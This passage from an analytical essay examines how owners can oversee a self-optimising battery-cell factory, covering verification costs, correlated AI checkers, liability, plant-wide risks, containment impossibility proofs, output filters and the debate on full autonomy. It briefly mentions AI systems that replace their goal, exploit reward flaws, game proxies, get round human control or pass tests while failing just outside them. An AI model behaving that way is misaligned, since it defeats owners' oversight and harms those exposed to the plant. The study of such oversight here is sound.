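Keeping authority with people helps only if they can judge what they approve. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this ability will become the scarce resource as AI takes over more work. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine does it for less than a worker's wage, but it can do so safely only if it can also afford to verify the result. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". The cost of verifying a task is

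c = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the outcome to show whether a decision was good, and S is the expert's stock of experience. On the battery-cell line, a bad coating shows within hours, so coating is cheap to verify. A neglected roller may take four years to fail, which puts upkeep in the risky zone. The strict proportion between cost and delay is an assumption, and nobody has measured it in factories. Still, the formula shows why an independent gauge is valuable, because if a technician measures the roller every month, t falls from 48 months to one.

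Experience comes from doing the work, and it fades. In the model it settles at

S = (T_work + T_sim) / d

where T_work is the time spent on hands-on work each year, T_sim is the time spent on simulated practice, and d is the share of experience that fades each year. Suppose the line's engineers each do 1,000 hours of hands-on work a year and lose 20 per cent of their experience annually. Their stock settles at 5,000 hours. If automation takes over nine tenths of the work, it eventually falls to 500, and verification becomes ten times as expensive. Adding 400 hours of simulator practice a year would raise the stock to 2,500 hours, so verification would cost only twice as much as before.

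With these numbers, the first half of the loss takes three and a half years to develop. A newly automated plant therefore still benefits from engineers who learned their trade before automation, so a good safety record in those years is weak evidence about how well their successors will supervise it.

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of entry-level work the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research on robotic surgery, where automation left trainees to pick up essential skills through "shadow learning", outside their normal training. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct a machine produce data later used to replace them. Simulated practice helps, but they acknowledge it cannot take people beyond existing knowledge, because a machine could learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

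Owners who run short of experts may use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if the checker and the system it checks have the same blind spots. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of bad schedules. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 per cent of bad schedules. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5 per cent, and a fourth checker of the same kind would barely improve this. Adding a technician with a gauge who misses 20 per cent, for unrelated reasons, would cut the figure to about 1 per cent.

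So owners should choose checkers that differ from one another, even when some are less accurate. Buying AI models from different suppliers is not enough if the models are all trained on the same maintenance records, because they could all predict few breakdowns. Physical measurement is the safer way to make checks independent. Catalini and colleagues also recommend tamper-evident logs and digital signatures, which would prove which version of the optimiser produced a schedule and what data it used, but not whether a faulty sensor had supplied that data.

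These replies largely meet the objection for a single production line, provided that the owners pay for practice and measurement while everything seems to be going well. They work less well for decisions such as how much the plant should produce over ten years, because no gauge exists for them and the outcome comes too late for anyone to learn much from it.

### Safeguards that cost money

Owners may decide not to pay for inspections. Catalini and colleagues model verification as a business decision in which a firm weighs the cost of checking against the share of the resulting harm that it must pay for. Suppose each independent inspection of the battery-cell line costs €10,000, and n inspections a year reduce the expected harm to €4 million / n. If the owners pay a share s of the harm, their cheapest choice is n = 20√s, so they buy fewer inspections when their share is smaller.

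| Share of the harm the owners pay | Inspections a year | Cost of inspections | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 25% | 10 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| 1% | 2 | €20,000 | €2,000,000 |

Owners who pay for 1 per cent of the harm save €180,000 on inspections and cause an extra €1.8 million of harm, nearly all of it to other people. A competitor that carried out 20 inspections anyway would have higher costs and might lose business. Customers could not easily reward it, since they cannot tell which cells come from a well-inspected line.

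The usual reply is to make carelessness more expensive for firms. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails, which would make firms bear more of the risk. They expect AI companies would then compete on their ability to guarantee results, since automation itself would be cheap for everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also favour governing AI with familiar tools such as regulation and liability. The example of the drug industry suggests that such tools can work.

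Liability works best when the harm appears soon and has a clear cause, but goal drift is slow, and a worn roller found after a fire would not show whether drift was to blame. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a fire does €1 billion of damage and the company is worth €50 million, its owners face only 5 per cent of the loss. Compulsory insurance would deal with this better than liability alone and would give an outsider with money at stake a reason to inspect the plant. But the insurer would need to see a record of changes to the objective, and the law would have to require the company to keep one.

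Competition is less of a problem where neglect hurts only the owners. If skipping upkeep leads to early repair bills but endangers no one else, the owners already pay the full cost, so they need better information more than a law. Managers whose pay depends on annual results may still put this year's output ahead of upkeep.

The reply is weaker between countries. Catalini and colleagues treat the international race in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country cares about its lead over the others and falls behind if it slows down for safety, so all of them settle for less safety than they would choose together. The model concerns national security, but governments competing for battery factories could face similar pressure to relax their rules.

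### Plants that are safe one at a time

Suppose 200 battery plants are each limited to 5 megawatts of electricity, and their optimisers all respond to the same hourly price. When the price falls, they could together increase demand by up to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Every plant would be within its limit, so an inspector at any one of them would find nothing wrong.

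Chin and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a system that can handle any one disturbance fails when many occur together. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In the electricity example, the operator might be unable to keep the grid stable even though no optimiser was running it.

The best reply is to set limits for the network as well as for each plant. An electricity grid already has an operator, who could restrict how quickly large users change their demand. Often nobody has that role for raw materials, freight or prices. Liability does not help much either, because a court would struggle to say which of 200 plants caused a shortage when each had behaved normally.

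Containment is weakest at the level of a whole industry. The safeguards for a single plant limit that plant's energy, schedules and authority, but together they do not limit the industry. In the production web scenario, the harm comes from trade between companies, and better rule engines inside each factory would not change that trade. Authorities would need data from many plants at once and the power to set joint limits, which is as much a political problem as an engineering one.

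### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some authors argue that containment must fail for mathematical reasons. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, ask whether any program could reliably predict that another will harm people. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker exists that can take any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running them would harm people.
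2. Take any program T with an input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T finishes, whichever program T is. Turing's theorem rules this out, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, such as keeping the goal its owners set. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

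The theorem rules out only a universal test, as does the result that Li and colleagues use to justify checkpoints. Anyone can still prove that a program which prints a zero and stops is harmless. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted programs in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but they consider this useless for a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world. An optimiser that divides nine hours of machine time is much more like a train scheduler than a superintelligence.

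In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result and conclude that engineers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe. In one of their designs, a filter checks each output of an AI model and, if the output breaks the rules, substitutes a default known to be acceptable.

This would work on the battery-cell line. If the optimiser divides the nine hours into half-hour blocks, it has 190 possible schedules, and 120 of them include at least two hours of upkeep. The filter lets those 120 through and replaces any other with a default schedule of three hours for each use. The proof that the machines always get at least two hours of upkeep is short, because every schedule that leaves the filter includes them. As with Simplex, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the optimiser, provided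 the filter also supplies the default when the optimiser fails to answer in time.

Testing the optimiser itself on every possible input would be impractical. Ten sensors with 256 possible readings each can produce 2⁸⁰ combinations, which would take about 38 million years to test at a billion per second. The filter avoids this by checking the optimiser's output, which has few possible values, instead of the inputs.

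Melo and colleagues point out that the main practical difficulty is writing the filter's rule, and a rule about upkeep hours still leaves room for proxy gaming. They also note that a guarantee about single outputs may fail once the system runs in a loop. For example, a filter that compared each schedule only with the previous week's would miss slow drift, just as a control chart with a moving baseline does, but using a fixed minimum would avoid this problem.

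Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, the preservation of safety through a change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Adding a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would need a supervisor too.

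That conclusion is too strong for a plant with a fixed filter. The theorem assumes that self-modification can turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If the optimiser can rewrite everything about itself except the filter, its schedules may keep changing for years, but none of its changes can break the two-hour rule. Gumbau Mezquita identifies restrictions on self-modification as a way round the theorem, but would probably call such a plant narrow rather than general, which is a small loss for a battery-cell line.

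Gumbau Mezquita also describes a system that passes every test at every stage but always fails just outside the tested cases, so a perfect test record does not prove safety. Another result shows that a system that starts using a new version before its check is complete will always run unchecked for a time. A plant can avoid this by using the old version until the check is finished.

The requisite variety argument concerns an overseer's capacity and does not prove that containment is impossible, although it sometimes comes close to an impossibility claim. Chin and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them to follow, who cannot decide what to do and so predictably fails to act. But one response can cover many disturbances. Stopping the line is usually right for a fire, a jam or a dead sensor, and the overseer need not know which it is. It works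 poorly for a gradual decline in maintenance, because someone has to judge how much maintenance the machines need.

### Whether a plant should be fully autonomous

If safeguards leave these gaps, one option is never to let a plant run entirely alone. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) defend this position with twelve arguments in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. On their three-level scale, a system at level 1 achieves objectives set by others, a system at level 2 also adapts to changes around it, and a system at level 3 develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. A self-optimising plant in the Paderborn sense could therefore reach level 3 without being fully autonomous, as long as its owners actually oversaw it.

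Several of their arguments apply directly to factories, where an AI might replace its original goal, exploit flaws in its reward, get round human control or make decisions based on data that an attacker has altered. Others, such as those about social bias and job losses, are reasons for caution about AI in general but have little to do with whether a production line keeps its goal.

Their evidence is uneven. They cite a chart from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. The count comes from news reports, and both AI use and press interest in AI grew greatly after ChatGPT appeared. So the rise does not show that each system became more dangerous, or that autonomy was the cause.

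Adewumi and colleagues also rely on people to provide the oversight, although one of the twelve arguments is that people trust AI blindly and stop checking it. They leave the form of that oversight to developers and others in each field. Given the evidence about complacency, having people watch a screen would add little. People would add much more by setting the objective, measuring the machines independently and approving changes at checkpoints.

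Wei disagrees and considers a closed factory one of the easiest places to make autonomy safe. A self-driving car on an open road can meet an almost endless variety of rare events, whereas a factory controls its space, its processes and most of the faults that can occur. Wei therefore thinks factories may achieve reliable autonomy before cars do, and sees manufacturing as a natural place to test how people might govern AI.

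This argument is convincing for movement and for single processes, and the distillation column in Japan is a good example. But a factory is not fully closed. Orders, electricity prices and raw materials come from outside, and the machines age. Wei also reports that the tests of large AI models in manufacturing took place in laboratories and left out ordinary disturbances such as sudden changes in lighting and faulty incoming material. The main risk on the battery-cell line is a gradual loss of upkeep under ordinary conditions rather than a rare event, and a controlled environment does nothing to prevent it.

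The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Adewumi and colleagues do not object to autonomous machines under responsible oversight, and Wei wants people to keep ultimate control. They disagree about whether people can safely leave the production system alone once it has performed well for long enough. Wei acknowledges that if AI never becomes reliable enough, people would again make the factory's decisions with AI assistance, and the factory would still keep much of the improvement in automation. It would lose benefits such as automatic scheduling across production lines and the ability to build its own equipment.

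For the battery-cell line, the last step towards full autonomy would save the owners very little work. The optimiser could already make every daily decision. The owners' remaining work might take ten days a year, made up of a one-day checkpoint each quarter and half a day of independent measurement each month. Those days are also the only time anyone compares the plant's condition with what the owners wanted from it.
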